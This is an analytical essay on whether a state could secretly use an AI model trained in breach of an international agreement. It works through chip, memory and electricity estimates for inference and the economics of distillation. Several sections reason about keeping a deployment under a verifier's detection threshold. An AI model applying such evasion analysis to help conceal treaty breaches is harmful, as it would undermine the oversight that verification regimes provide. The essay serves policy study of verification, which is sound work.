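# Distillation, Inference Efficiency and the Detectability of a Covert AI Model in Use

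## The assumption that using a powerful model requires visible infrastructure

A covert model is an AI model that a party to an international agreement has trained in breach of its terms, without the other parties noticing. Any agreement to limit the training of powerful AI is obviously vulnerable to this. One reply is that secret training would gain a state very little, because the state would have to use the model widely to benefit from it. On this view, wide use takes so many specialised chips and so much electricity that other states would notice and discover the breach, even if they had missed the training.

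Two developments put the reply in doubt: distillation and the falling cost of running models of any size. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one to reproduce much of what the large one does. Both developments reduce the hardware needed for a given amount of use. Whether they reduce it enough to keep a covert model hidden depends on how much use a state needs and on what a verifier (the state or body that checks whether a party keeps the agreement) can detect.

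### Training, inference and the hardware behind them

A powerful AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and the code that applies them to an input. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, divides a model's life into three phases. Training creates the model, fine-tuning refines its behaviour, and inference runs it.

A model processes text as tokens, which are pieces about the length of a short word. It generates its answer one token at a time and uses its parameters again for each one, so the cost of inference grows with the amount of text it handles. Training is a single large expense, but inference takes money and electricity for as long as anyone uses the model. Inference is most expensive when the model runs as an agent, an instance that works through a task in many steps, such as reading files, writing code, testing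 it and trying again. A state that wants to run a thousand agents at once can give them all the same parameters, but it needs enough hardware to generate a thousand streams of tokens.

Training and inference both run on AI chips, processors built for the arithmetic that models require. The H100, made by the American company Nvidia, is often used as a standard for comparing them. Operators mount the chips in servers, link the servers into clusters and house the clusters in data centres with their own power supply and cooling. A model's deployment footprint is the chips, electricity, buildings and staff needed to use it at a given scale.

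### Why an agreement would limit training

States might want limits because they expect some models to be dangerous to everyone, whoever builds them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, gives as examples models that make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain and models that escape human control. A state that holds back alone may fall behind its rivals and suffer the harm anyway. Restraint therefore has to be mutual, and each state will want evidence that the others are complying.

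Training is an attractive place to look for that evidence because it requires computing power ("compute"), which comes in the form of heavy equipment. A model's other two ingredients, data and algorithms, are easy to copy and conceal. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists five reasons for basing verification on compute: developers of the most capable models need it, outsiders can detect it, suppliers can withhold it, inspectors can measure it, and few companies control it. One manufacturer, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

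*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) calls a large training run a "reasonably visible industrial event" that can produce evidence before the developer has finished the model, let alone deployed it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) focuses on pre-training, the first and usually the largest part of the process. Pre-training is easier to monitor because it uses so much compute, and its size gives a rough indication of how dangerous the resulting model might be, though the paper calls this indication highly imperfect.

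An agreement could also restrict use. The sample rules that Baker and colleagues list include a halt on both further development and large-scale deployment of a model for as long as it poses unmanageable security risks. The argument about covert models is about cases where the limit on training has already failed.

### The argument in five premises

1. A state may manage to train a powerful model without the verifier noticing.
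2. The model gives the state a strategic advantage only when the state uses it.
3. Use on a strategic scale needs a large inference buildout, with many chips and much electricity.
4. Large buildouts are visible to other states.
5. Use therefore exposes the breach, and does so early enough for other states to respond.

Distillation and more efficient inference cast doubt on the third premise. If a smaller model can do the work, or if engineers can serve the same model on fewer chips, the buildout shrinks. The fourth premise matters only if the third holds. Even if large buildouts are visible, their visibility won't expose a state that can get what it wants from a small one.

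The first premise is also in tension with the fourth, even without any gain in efficiency. Scher and Thiergart describe how a state could disguise a training run on 100,000 H100s by spreading it over twenty sites with 5,000 chips each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, which they consider too little to serve as a useful signal. They think a state could probably hide each site if it already had the chips. The state could then use the same chips for inference as soon as training ended. The argument therefore works against such a state only if strategic use requires much more hardware than the secret training did, or can be detected in some other way. The problem is less acute if the state trained on declared chips and falsified its records, because the verifier then still knows where the chips are.

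The second premise is plausible, since parameters on a storage drive can't be used to design weapons or write code until someone runs the model. But a state that has the parameters can keep copies in several places, and later discovery doesn't undo that. Daley writes that a regime which detects a prohibited run only after training and copying "provides information, not a warning". Harack and colleagues sketch a case in which two rivals both regard development, rather than deployment, as the main way power could shift between them. The rivals keep their training in large data centres at known locations, where each can watch the other, and allow inference in movable, containerised data centres. States might adopt such containers to keep their locations secret. Under such an agreement, neither rival could count on seeing the other's inference hardware from outside.

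The fifth premise adds a deadline by requiring that other parties learn of a breach while they can still act on it. The responses that Baker and colleagues list include sanctions, export controls, reciprocal violation and, at the extreme, cyber or military attack. Any of these is less useful once the violator has gained its advantage.

### What the verification literature assumes

Taken whole, the argument claims more than the main studies of verification do. Parts of it appear in them, usually with a reservation attached.

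Scher and Thiergart come closest to this assumption when they discuss how one state might judge another's AI from a distance. They suggest that the owners of powerful systems may deploy them widely because the economic gains would be so large. Outsiders could then estimate the systems' capability from their economic impact, from the spread of automation, or by trying them. This approach relies on visible effects rather than visible buildings and power lines, and it depends on the owner wanting customers. For systems kept secret inside an organisation, Scher and Thiergart expect monitoring to be harder and point to spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews as sources.

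Their view of the hardware conflicts with the third premise. They note that inference typically needs less compute than training. If a model still needed more than, say, 64 leading chips to run, they think controlling all suitable hardware might be feasible but would be very difficult. At the power per chip in their 5,000-chip example, 64 chips draw less than 80 kilowatts. If the model ran on consumer hardware, they think control would probably be infeasible, though restrictions on data-centre chips could still matter if consumer machines ran the model much more slowly. They expect that substantial risk will at some point come from inference on existing models, and that governance will then be "much more difficult" than when a dangerous actor must first pay for an expensive training run.

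Baker and colleagues limit their scope to "large-scale" AI for practical reasons, and do not infer that small deployments are harmless. They define large-scale as development or deployment that uses thousands of high-end chips over multiple months, and their target is the development of frontier models (the most capable of the day) and the mass deployment associated with it. Verifying much smaller uses would require intrusive checks on consumer equipment, since they calculate that 100 high-end gaming processors have the computing power of 33 H100s. They say it is unclear whether a frontier model has to run at scale to be dangerous, and they list this gap in coverage as a drawback of their approach.

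Small-scale use would evade several detection methods. Whistleblowing and interviews work best when many people know the secret, but a small deployment needs only a few people. Sensors that estimate a data centre's activity from outside, for instance from its power draw, could miss a small deployment because its activity falls within their margin of error. Security features built into the chips, or devices that intercept the traffic between them, might do better, but most of that technology still needs substantial development.

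Baker and colleagues also write that economic, scientific or military changes could reveal a prohibited deployment, but perhaps only after it had caused harm or yielded an unfair advantage. Those signs could come even later if the violator kept the model inside one organisation, for example to speed up its own AI research. Even if a field visibly leapt ahead, the verifier would still have to work out whether ordinary progress, permitted AI or prohibited AI was the cause. This is a direct objection to the fifth premise, and it holds whatever the price of inference.

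Harack and colleagues do not rely on the assumption either. They plan for unfavourable conditions, including training that works well across scattered sites and rapid progress in algorithms, so that the same capability takes less compute. They note that creating the largest models took tens of thousands of leading chips and hundreds of millions of dollars at the time of writing, but that once a model's parameters are public, someone can modify it and run it on a small scale on consumer hardware for thousands of dollars. A covert model is not public, but it too takes far less to run than to create. They also warn that the consequences of a breach may be delayed, subtle or hidden by the violator.

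The fourth premise has better support, though mostly for training. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's description of compute as detectable refers to large-scale development. Inference on an equally large cluster would presumably be about as conspicuous, since it would occupy the same kind of buildings and draw comparable power. Harack and colleagues note that the naval treaties of the early twentieth century needed no cooperative inspection because states considered it infeasible to hide the building of a fleet. Visibility is less adequate for monitoring data centres. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates of around 500 worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and note that most data-centre electricity at the time went to work other than AI. A cluster of moderate size could be hard to distinguish from these ordinary facilities, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track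 chips from the factory onwards than search for secret buildings.

Recent changes in how models work give some support to the third premise. Reasoning models use more compute during inference to reach better answers, and Harack and colleagues point out that inference may therefore account for more of the total burden than it used to. Daley adds that this extra computation can produce new capabilities without a new training run. If a covert model gives its best results only when it reasons at length, or when many copies work on a problem together, its owner would need more hardware than the minimum required to run it.

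### Hiding the use, and getting enough from it

Whether a state can hide its use of the model is easily confused with whether the use it can hide is enough to matter. A model running on one server in an office basement may be almost impossible to find, yet do too little work to affect relations between states.

The minimum footprint is the hardware needed to run one working copy of the model, and it largely determines whether a state can hide any use of the model at all. The footprint per agent is the extra hardware needed for each additional copy running at the same time, and it determines how much the state can accomplish while keeping that use hidden.

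The comparison fits in one line. Let *H* be the largest number of chips that a state can operate without the verifier noticing, *w* the useful work that each chip does per month with the covert model, and *D* the work per month that some strategic purpose demands. The third and fourth premises together protect against that purpose only if

*D* > *H* × *w*.

Better detection lowers *H*, and more efficient inference raises *w*. Distillation also raises *w* for tasks the smaller model still does well. If the smaller model cannot do a task, *w* for that task is zero and adding chips will not help. *D* varies enormously with the purpose, so the argument can hold for a state that wants AI labour throughout its economy but fail for one that wants a few hard problems solved.

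*D* also depends on how long the state can wait. Baker and colleagues note that a smaller cluster can typically do the same work as a slightly larger one if it has slightly more time. Within limits, a state with no deadline can therefore work more slowly, using too few chips for the verifier to notice, while a state in a crisis or a close race may have to use more chips at once.

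## What determines the chips and electricity a deployment needs

To run a covert model, a state needs enough chip memory to hold it and enough chips to generate tokens as fast as its AI agents require. Memory determines most of the minimum footprint, while the rate at which each chip generates tokens determines most of the footprint per agent. That rate is also the main hardware component of *w*, the useful work per chip in the comparison above.

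### Fitting the model into memory

An AI chip can compute quickly only with parameters that sit in its own fast memory, which on an H100 holds 80 GB. The largest models are far too big for one chip, so operators divide the parameters among a group of linked chips that work as a single machine. The minimum footprint is the smallest group that holds everything:

chips in the smallest group = (total parameters × bytes per parameter + cache) ÷ memory per chip

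Each agent needs its own key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the text the model has already processed. Without it, the model would have to reprocess the whole text before generating each new token.

Suppose a teacher, the kind of large model a developer might distil into a smaller one, has 2 trillion parameters. If each is stored in 8 bits, or one byte, the weights occupy 2,000 GB. Twenty-five H100s have exactly that much memory, which leaves none for caches. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so a practical choice is four servers, with 32 chips and 2,560 GB in total. This leaves 560 GB for the agents' caches.

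Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a real model of about this kind. According to Spheron, a company that rents out AI chips, it has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, and its published weights take up only 1.56 TB because it stores most of them in fewer than 8 bits each. Moonshot recommends running it on 64 or more chips in order to serve many users well. Running the model at all takes much less hardware. Spheron ran K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, whose weights are the same size, on a single server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips. The invented teacher would also fit into one such server, since eight B300s together have about 2,300 GB of memory.

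### Generating tokens for many agents

Once the model is in memory, the cost of further agents depends on speed:

chips per agent = tokens per second per agent ÷ tokens per second per chip

The operator can choose how fast the agents work. The number of tokens a chip can produce is harder to determine because arithmetic speed, memory speed and the cache all limit it.

For each token, the chip multiplies every active parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, so it performs about two operations per active parameter. In a mixture-of-experts model, which divides most of its parameters into blocks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them, the active parameters are a small share of the total. If the teacher has 100 billion active parameters, each token takes about 200 billion operations. An H100 can nominally perform 2 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second,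 enough for 10,000 tokens. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, derives the cost of serving a model from the properties of the chips and assumes that a chip can sustain about 70% of its nominal arithmetic speed, which would allow 7,000 tokens a second. These figures leave out the operations that relate each token to the earlier text, which can outnumber the rest when the text is long.

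Real deployments produce far fewer tokens than the chips' arithmetic speed would allow, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Each time the model uses a parameter, the chip has to move it from memory to its arithmetic units. An H100 reads its memory at about 3.3 TB per second, so reading all 80 GB takes about 24 milliseconds. All the chips in a group read their shares of the weights at the same time, and one pass through the weights normally gives each agent one token. If the memory is full, each agent can therefore receive at most about 41 tokens per second. Speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large one checks them in a single pass, can raise this limit.

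If a model uses all its parameters for every token, reading the weights takes nearly as long for one agent as for many, so operators serve agents in batches. Batching helps mixture-of-experts models less at first, because each additional agent may use different experts. Serving a single agent with the teacher requires reading about 100 GB of weights per token. With 320 agents, nearly every expert is in use and the hardware reads all 2,000 GB, but that is only about 6 GB per token. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites a measured case in which raising simultaneous requests from 8 to 48 cut the cost by a factor of 2.6.

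Larger batches stop helping once the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. For a model that uses all its parameters for every token, Erdil's simplest formula puts this point at

batch size = bytes per parameter × operations per second ÷ (2 × bytes read per second),

which is about 300 for an H100 at 8 bits. The teacher reads up to twenty times as many parameters as any one token uses, so it reaches the same balance only at about 6,000 agents per group.

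A group of 32 H100s can't hold that many, because the caches run out of room first:

agents per group ≤ (memory of the group − memory for weights) ÷ cache per agent

At 1.5 GB per agent, 560 GB is enough for 373 agents. How much text 1.5 GB covers depends on the model's design. Erdil puts the cache at about 60 KB per token for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model designed to keep the cache small, and 360 KB for the French model Mistral Large 2. So 1.5 GB holds about 25,000 tokens for DeepSeek-V3 and about 4,000 for Mistral Large 2. Caches also take time to read, and batching doesn't reduce that time per agent, since each cache serves only its own agent. With texts of 100,000 tokens, Mistral Large 2 needs 36 GB per agent, and a group serving more than seven agents spends longer reading caches than weights. *FengHuang* (2025) notes that large serving systems reserve most of their chip memory for the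 cache, because bigger batches make better use of the chips.

### Ten thousand agents, and a million

Suppose each H100 running the teacher produces 500 tokens per second, and each agent receives 50 tokens per second and uses 1.5 GB of cache. Each chip then serves ten agents, so the smallest deployment of this model, a group of 32 chips, serves about 320. This is within the memory limit of 373 agents. Ten thousand agents need about 1,000 chips, and a million need about 100,000.

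The electricity estimates are based on 1.275 kW for each chip and its share of the server, plus 30% for cooling and electrical losses, or about 1.66 kW per chip. A single group draws 53 kW, 10,000 agents draw 1.7 MW and a million draw 166 MW. These figures may be somewhat high. Scher and Thiergart's site of 5,000 H100s at 6 MW works out to 1.2 kW per chip, and the throughput figures in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T — GB300 NVL72 vs H200* imply about 1.4 kW for an H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory.

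A million agents would thus use as many chips as the secret training run that Scher and Thiergart describe, which is spread across twenty sites. Ten thousand agents would use a fifth of the chips at one of those sites.

The result is very sensitive to the cache. If each agent needs 15 GB instead of 1.5, a group of 32 has room for only 37 agents, and 10,000 agents need about 8,600 chips and 14 MW. Most of the increase comes from the small size of the groups. Every group holds a full copy of the weights, which fills 78% of its memory. Larger groups hold fewer copies for the same number of chips, and so leave more room for caches:

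| Chips per group | Memory left for caches | Agents per group at 15 GB each | Chips for 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 560 GB | 37 | about 8,600 |
| 64 | 3,120 GB | 208 | about 3,100 |
| 128 | 8,240 GB | 549 | about 2,300 |

However large the groups, the number can't fall below about 1,900, because the caches alone fill that many chips.

Memory also limits what a patient state can save by running its agents slowly, because a slow agent takes up as much memory as a fast one. At 25 tokens per second, half the original speed, 10,000 agents would need about 860 chips with 1.5 GB per agent and groups of 32, rather than the 500 that the formula for chips per agent suggests. Where there is memory to spare, slower agents allow more total work per chip. In SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300*, throughput per chip was almost four times as high at 30 tokens per second per user as at 200.

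### How realistic the assumed throughput is

The least reliable number in the example is the 500 tokens per second per chip. DeepSeek published figures for its own service in early 2025, which are a good test of that number because they describe real traffic on similar hardware. It ran DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning version, R1, on H800s, a variant of the H100 for the Chinese market. Both models have 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active.

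Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reports that each eight-chip server processes 73,700 input tokens per second if it handles users' text, or produces 14,800 output tokens per second if it generates replies. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reports traffic of 608 billion input tokens and 168 billion output tokens over 24 hours, with each user receiving 20 to 22 output tokens per second. These figures imply about 227 servers, or 1,800 chips, generating some 93,000 replies at any moment. That is about 1,070 output tokens per second per chip, counting the chips that only process input. The teacher has 2.7 times as many active parameters, so a crude adjustment gives about 400 output tokens per second per chip for the teacher.

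Erdil's calculation gives a lower figure, though at a higher speed. His efficient setup for DeepSeek-V3 uses 54 H100s to serve 247 requests at 116 tokens per second each, or about 530 tokens per second per chip. The same adjustment lowers this to about 200 for the teacher. At 50 tokens per second per agent, the right figure is probably between the two. If it were 300, then 10,000 agents would need about 1,700 chips and 2.8 MW.

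The assumed speed of 50 tokens per second per agent is also hard to reach with a group of 32 H100s. For each pass, the group has to read 2,000 GB of weights and 480 GB of caches. Erdil assumes that chips sustain 75% of their nominal reading speed. A pass then takes 31 milliseconds and each agent gets 32 tokens per second, not counting time for communication between chips. Reaching 50 therefore requires speculative decoding, which can double the speed in his model. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) fitted a similar model to 111 real test runs and found an effective reading speed of only 30% of nominal, a figure that also includes some communication delays. At that rate the group completes about 13 passes per second, and even the threefold gain that Epoch AI expects from the best speculative decoding would leave each agent below 40 tokens per second.

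An operator without DeepSeek's engineering could do much worse. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that continuously tests AI chips, measured R1 with publicly available software on requests of 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens. At 50 tokens per second per user, its *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports 74 tokens per second per chip, and its *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* reports 982. Both figures include input tokens, so the output was only about 8 and 109 tokens per second per chip. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so the difference probably comes largely from memory. R1's 8-bit weights fit into a server of eight H200s but not one of eight H100s.

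DeepSeek had an advantage partly because its users accepted slower replies and sent less input per token of output, but scale probably explains more of it. According to DeepSeek's own description, reposted in DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), the company spreads the experts over many servers, which allows much larger batches and means each chip has to read only the few experts it holds. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) likewise finds that output per server rises as the operator adds servers to the group.

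A small covert deployment would have neither the traffic nor the chips for this. The cloud provider Lambda tested Kimi K3 on two servers with 16 B200 chips in total, which are a generation newer than the H100. With 32 simultaneous requests, each token took about 103 milliseconds, or roughly 10 tokens per second for each request and 20 per chip. A state that keeps its deployment small to avoid notice may therefore get much less work from each chip.

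The example also leaves out the computation needed to process input, such as files and the results of an agent's commands. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology*, which draws on real coding sessions, reports a median request with 142,000 input tokens and only 444 output tokens. Nearly all the input is already in the cache, however. In one illustrative request, the model uses 234,900 cached tokens, processes 1,600 new ones and generates 390. A chip can process new input tokens in parallel, which uses its arithmetic units far more efficiently than generating output does. At the 50% utilisation that Erdil considers likely for processing input, four new input tokens for each output token would add about 400 chips to the example's 1,000. An operator could avoid adding some of these chips by processing new input with idle arithmetic capacity on the generating chips.

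### Newer chips and longer tasks

By 2026 some data centres had chips two generations newer than the H100, and newer chips change the result considerably. Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems link 72 chips in one rack, so a single group has far more memory and faster internal connections than four H100 servers. Epoch AI estimates that a GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, can generate about 400,000 tokens per second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input. Adjusted for active parameters, that would be about 1,800 tokens per second per chip for the teacher, three to four times the assumed figure.

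The advantage shrinks as the text gets longer. Epoch AI estimates that total output from GB200 and GB300 chips falls to less than a third at 25,000 tokens of input and to a fortieth at 128,000. The calculation treats every request as new, so it overstates the loss for agents that can reuse their caches.

Tests with simulated agents avoid that problem. AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve at once while keeping each above a minimum speed. The company's *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* gives a mean input of about 27,000 tokens, which would fill 1.6 GB at DeepSeek-V3's cache size, close to the example. Vaughan (2026), in *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck*, reports the first results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. At a minimum of 20 tokens per second,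 each GB300 served 57.5 agents and each H200 only 1.4. At those rates, 10,000 agents would need about 174 GB300s or 7,100 H200s. The example's figure of 1,000 chips therefore looks too low for H100s and other chips of that age, and too high for newer ones.

In the benchmark, the GB300 runs 61,354 agents per megawatt and the H200 runs 2,594, counting only the power drawn by the chips themselves. SemiAnalysis's figures for Kimi K3 imply a total of about 2.1 kW per GB300. At that rate, 174 chips would draw around 370 kW, compared with 1.7 MW in the example. Part of the gain comes from the larger group size, since B300s in single servers ran about a third as many agents per megawatt as the GB300 rack.

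Longer tasks can undo most of this. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) describes a test of Kimi K3 on one server of eight B300s, using the coding sessions with a median input of 142,000 tokens. After loading the weights, the server had room for a cache of 3.25 million tokens. Throughput stopped rising above eight simultaneous sessions, or one per chip. With more sessions, they pushed each other's text out of the cache, and the share of input read from the cache fell below 10%, although 95% was possible in theory. At one session per chip, 10,000 simultaneous sessions would need about 10,000 B300s, more than the 8,600 H100s in the case with large caches.

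SemiAnalysis published this result within days of the model's release, and better software or larger groups would improve on it. Some sessions also involve several agents. Even so, two tests on the same generation of chips differ nearly sixtyfold in the number served per chip. Text length, group size, required speed and the model itself all contribute to the difference. A verifier that knew a covert model's size and the number of chips running it still could not estimate the number of agents to within a factor of ten. The operator could fit many more agents on the same chips by giving them tasks that need little text at a time.

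## How distillation makes a smaller model, and what it costs

The teacher in the example above needs 32 H100s to serve even one agent. A student with 10 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 10 GB, so it fits on one H100 and leaves 70 GB for caches. If each agent still uses 1.5 GB of cache, one H100 has room for 46 agents, and 10,000 agents need about 220 H100s instead of 1,000.

The state first has to make the student, though, which itself takes computing. It can train the student to match the teacher's output probabilities, train it on text the teacher wrote, or have the teacher grade text the student wrote. Developers often combine these methods. The most demanding way of making a student considered here takes several hundred times as much computing as the least demanding.

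### Matching the teacher's output probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary before it generates one. Ordinary training uses only the token that came next at each position in a text. If the text reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra", training raises the probability of "Canberra" and treats every other continuation as wrong. A good teacher model gives "Sydney" a far higher probability than "banana". A student model that copies those relative probabilities learns something about Australia that isn't in the sentence.

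Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name and its standard form, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators. They noticed that a well-trained teacher is often almost certain of its answer. The informative differences then lie among tiny probabilities that hardly affect training. Their remedy was a temperature, *T*, which flattens the distribution. If the teacher's raw score for token *a* is *z*(*a*), its probability is

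*p*(*a*) = exp(*z*(*a*) ÷ *T*) ÷ Σ exp(*z*(*b*) ÷ *T*),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In normal use *T* is 1. Suppose the raw scores for "Canberra", "Sydney" and "banana" are 5, 3 and 0, and ignore all other tokens. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities are 88%, 12% and 0.6%. At a temperature of 2 they are 69%, 25% and 6%, so the less likely tokens count for much more.

The developer computes the student's probabilities *q*(*a*) at the same temperature and adjusts the student's parameters to reduce

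loss = −*T*² × Σ *p*(*a*) × log *q*(*a*).

This loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The factor *T*² compensates for the higher temperature, which shrinks each adjustment by roughly that amount. Developers often add a small share of the ordinary loss so that the student also learns directly from the correct token.

Hinton's team tested the method on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74. In another trial, they removed every 3 from the examples used for distillation. After they corrected a single number that made the smaller network answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, despite having seen none in training. The large network's probabilities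 for the other digits had evidently carried information about 3s. The team also distilled ten speech-recognition models into a single model the size of one of them, which kept more than 80% of the accuracy gained by combining the ten.

With language models, developers apply the same loss at every position in a very long text. In *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026), Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues ran a teacher with 8 billion parameters over 1.7 trillion tokens and used its outputs to train three students, the largest with 4 billion parameters. For each token they stored only the 256 highest of about 131,000 probabilities, which still filled 1.5 petabytes. Running the teacher took 1.4×10^22 operations, and training the largest student took 2.0×10^22. The whole project, including the two smaller students, used about 12% of the computation used to train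 the teacher. The teacher has to process the text only once, so each further student adds only the computation for its own training.

A developer that has the teacher's weights can also build the student out of them. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how Mistral AI did this for its Ministral 3 models. The company pruned a 24-billion-parameter model by removing the layers that changed their input least and narrowing the rest. It then trained the resulting 14-billion-parameter model to match the original's probabilities, and repeated the process to make models with 8 and 3 billion parameters. This took between 1 and 3 trillion tokens, whereas Llama 3 and Qwen3, two comparable model families, took 15 and 36 trillion. The 14-billion-parameter model nearly matches its parent on most benchmarks.

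Much of the saving comes from starting with the weights of a trained model. *Small LLMs* (2026) compares a 4-billion-parameter model pruned from Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with one of the same size that started from random weights. After each had trained on 10 billion tokens, the pruned model averaged 66.3% on a set of benchmarks and the other averaged 46.8%. The comparison does not count the training of the larger model, which a state with a finished covert model has already done.

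### Training on text the teacher wrote

A simpler method is to have the teacher answer many questions, discard the bad answers, and fine-tune an existing small model on the rest as ordinary text. The student learns only from the tokens the teacher produced, without the probabilities of the alternatives. In return, the developer can choose a hundred thousand solutions that concentrate on exactly the skills they want.

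DeepSeek used this method with R1. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) lists students with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, all of which began as openly published models from other companies. DeepSeek fine-tuned them on about 800,000 samples it had generated and filtered with R1 and related models.

DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could acquire the same skill without a teacher. It applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to a model with 32 billion parameters and compared it with the student of the same size. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. R1 had acquired much of its reasoning ability this way, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, the student solved 72.6% and the model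 trained by reinforcement learning solved 47.0%, according to the case study in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).

A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only reward solutions the small model already finds sometimes. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) supports this by measuring how many problems a model can solve when given many tries. Reinforcement learning did not expand the range of problems the original model could solve, but a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 could solve problems that its original model could not. Training on R1's text had exposed it to ways of reasoning that it would rarely or never have produced on its own.

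DeepSeek's comparison covers one competition and one attempt at reinforcement learning, which other engineers might have run better. But the gap of more than 25 points is too large to be explained by chance, even with only 30 questions, and Alibaba soon got a similar result with different models and another kind of distillation.

### Grading the student's own attempts

A student trained only on its teacher's text has no examples of how to continue after an error that the teacher would not have made, so one such error makes further errors more likely. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this problem compounds over the long sequences of steps that agents take. If a student has a 1% chance of making such an error at each step, it has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 steps.

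On-policy distillation addresses this by letting the student write and the teacher grade ("policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for a model's way of acting). The student attempts a problem. The developer then runs the teacher over the attempt to find out how probable the teacher would have considered each token at that point. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation*, write the grade for a token in its usual form as

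grade = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability).

If the student chose a token it had given a probability of 50%, and the teacher gives that token 5%, the grade is −2.3 and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 80%, the grade is +0.5. This corrects the student at the token where it went wrong, including in situations the teacher would never have reached.

Reinforcement learning usually gives one grade for a whole attempt, which may be thousands of tokens long. On-policy distillation grades every token, so each attempt teaches the student far more, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares the two methods on one of Alibaba's small Qwen3 models. The model scored 67.6% on AIME 2024 after 17,920 GPU-hours (about 750 chip-days) of reinforcement learning, and 74.4% after 1,800 GPU-hours (75 chip-days)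 of on-policy distillation. These figures leave out the compute used to train the teacher. Alibaba made all its smaller Qwen3 models in two phases. It first trained each on text from larger models, which taught basic reasoning, and then had a larger model correct the student's own attempts.

By 2026 on-policy distillation had become a standard part of training large models. DeepSeek had previously used a stage of reinforcement learning on all subjects together, but for V4 it replaced that stage with on-policy distillation. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company first trained more than ten specialist models, in fields such as mathematics and coding, and then distilled them all into one model. DeepSeek's software can handle teachers with trillions of parameters each. To save memory, it stores the teacher's last internal state for each token and recomputes the probabilities from that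 state only when they are needed.

DeepSeek compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, rather than grading only the token the student chose. Single-token grades take less computation but are noisier, and DeepSeek found that they often made training unstable. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) also describes using the full comparison, for a model with 250 billion parameters. The full comparison isn't essential, since *Motif 3* (2026) reports merging seven specialists with single-token grades alone. It also doesn't require a large cluster, since *LoongSage* (2026) reports using it on one server with eight chips to train a student with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active.

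Most of these projects combined the skills of several models and did not aim to make a much smaller one. They are good evidence that the technique works at the scale of a frontier model, but they don't show how small the student can be.

### When distillation beats ordinary training

The largest controlled study of distillation's costs concerns the first method, matching probabilities over a large body of existing text. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained teachers and students of between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They varied the size of each model and the amount of text separately, and fitted a formula that predicts how well a student will do. Simplified, it is

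*L*(student) = *L*(teacher) + *m* × (*A* ÷ *N*^α + *B* ÷ *D*^β)^γ.

*L* is a model's average error in predicting the next token, *N* is the number of parameters in the student, and *D* is the number of tokens used in distillation. The other letters are constants, except for *m*, which depends on how good the teacher is compared with what the student could achieve through ordinary training. The formula matched the measurements to within about 1%. It leaves out the teacher's size and training data because they turned out to matter only through the teacher's error.

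Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only when the teacher already exists, or has other uses that justify training it, and the student is trained on less than a certain amount of text or computation. That amount rises with the student's size. Beyond it, ordinary training does as well, because a small model with enough data can reach the best performance its size allows without a teacher. A developer that wants only one small model, and has no teacher, should therefore train it directly.

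A state with a covert model automatically meets the first condition, but it is less clear whether the state would meet the second. Distilling over 10 trillion tokens would use about twenty times the largest amount of text in the study. With a very large teacher, most of the computation also goes into running the teacher. The computation needed to distill a 10-billion-parameter student over 10 trillion tokens, using the teacher from the example, could instead train the same small model directly on about 43 trillion tokens. Distillation would be the better use of that computation only if the teacher's probabilities made each token worth more than four ordinary ones.

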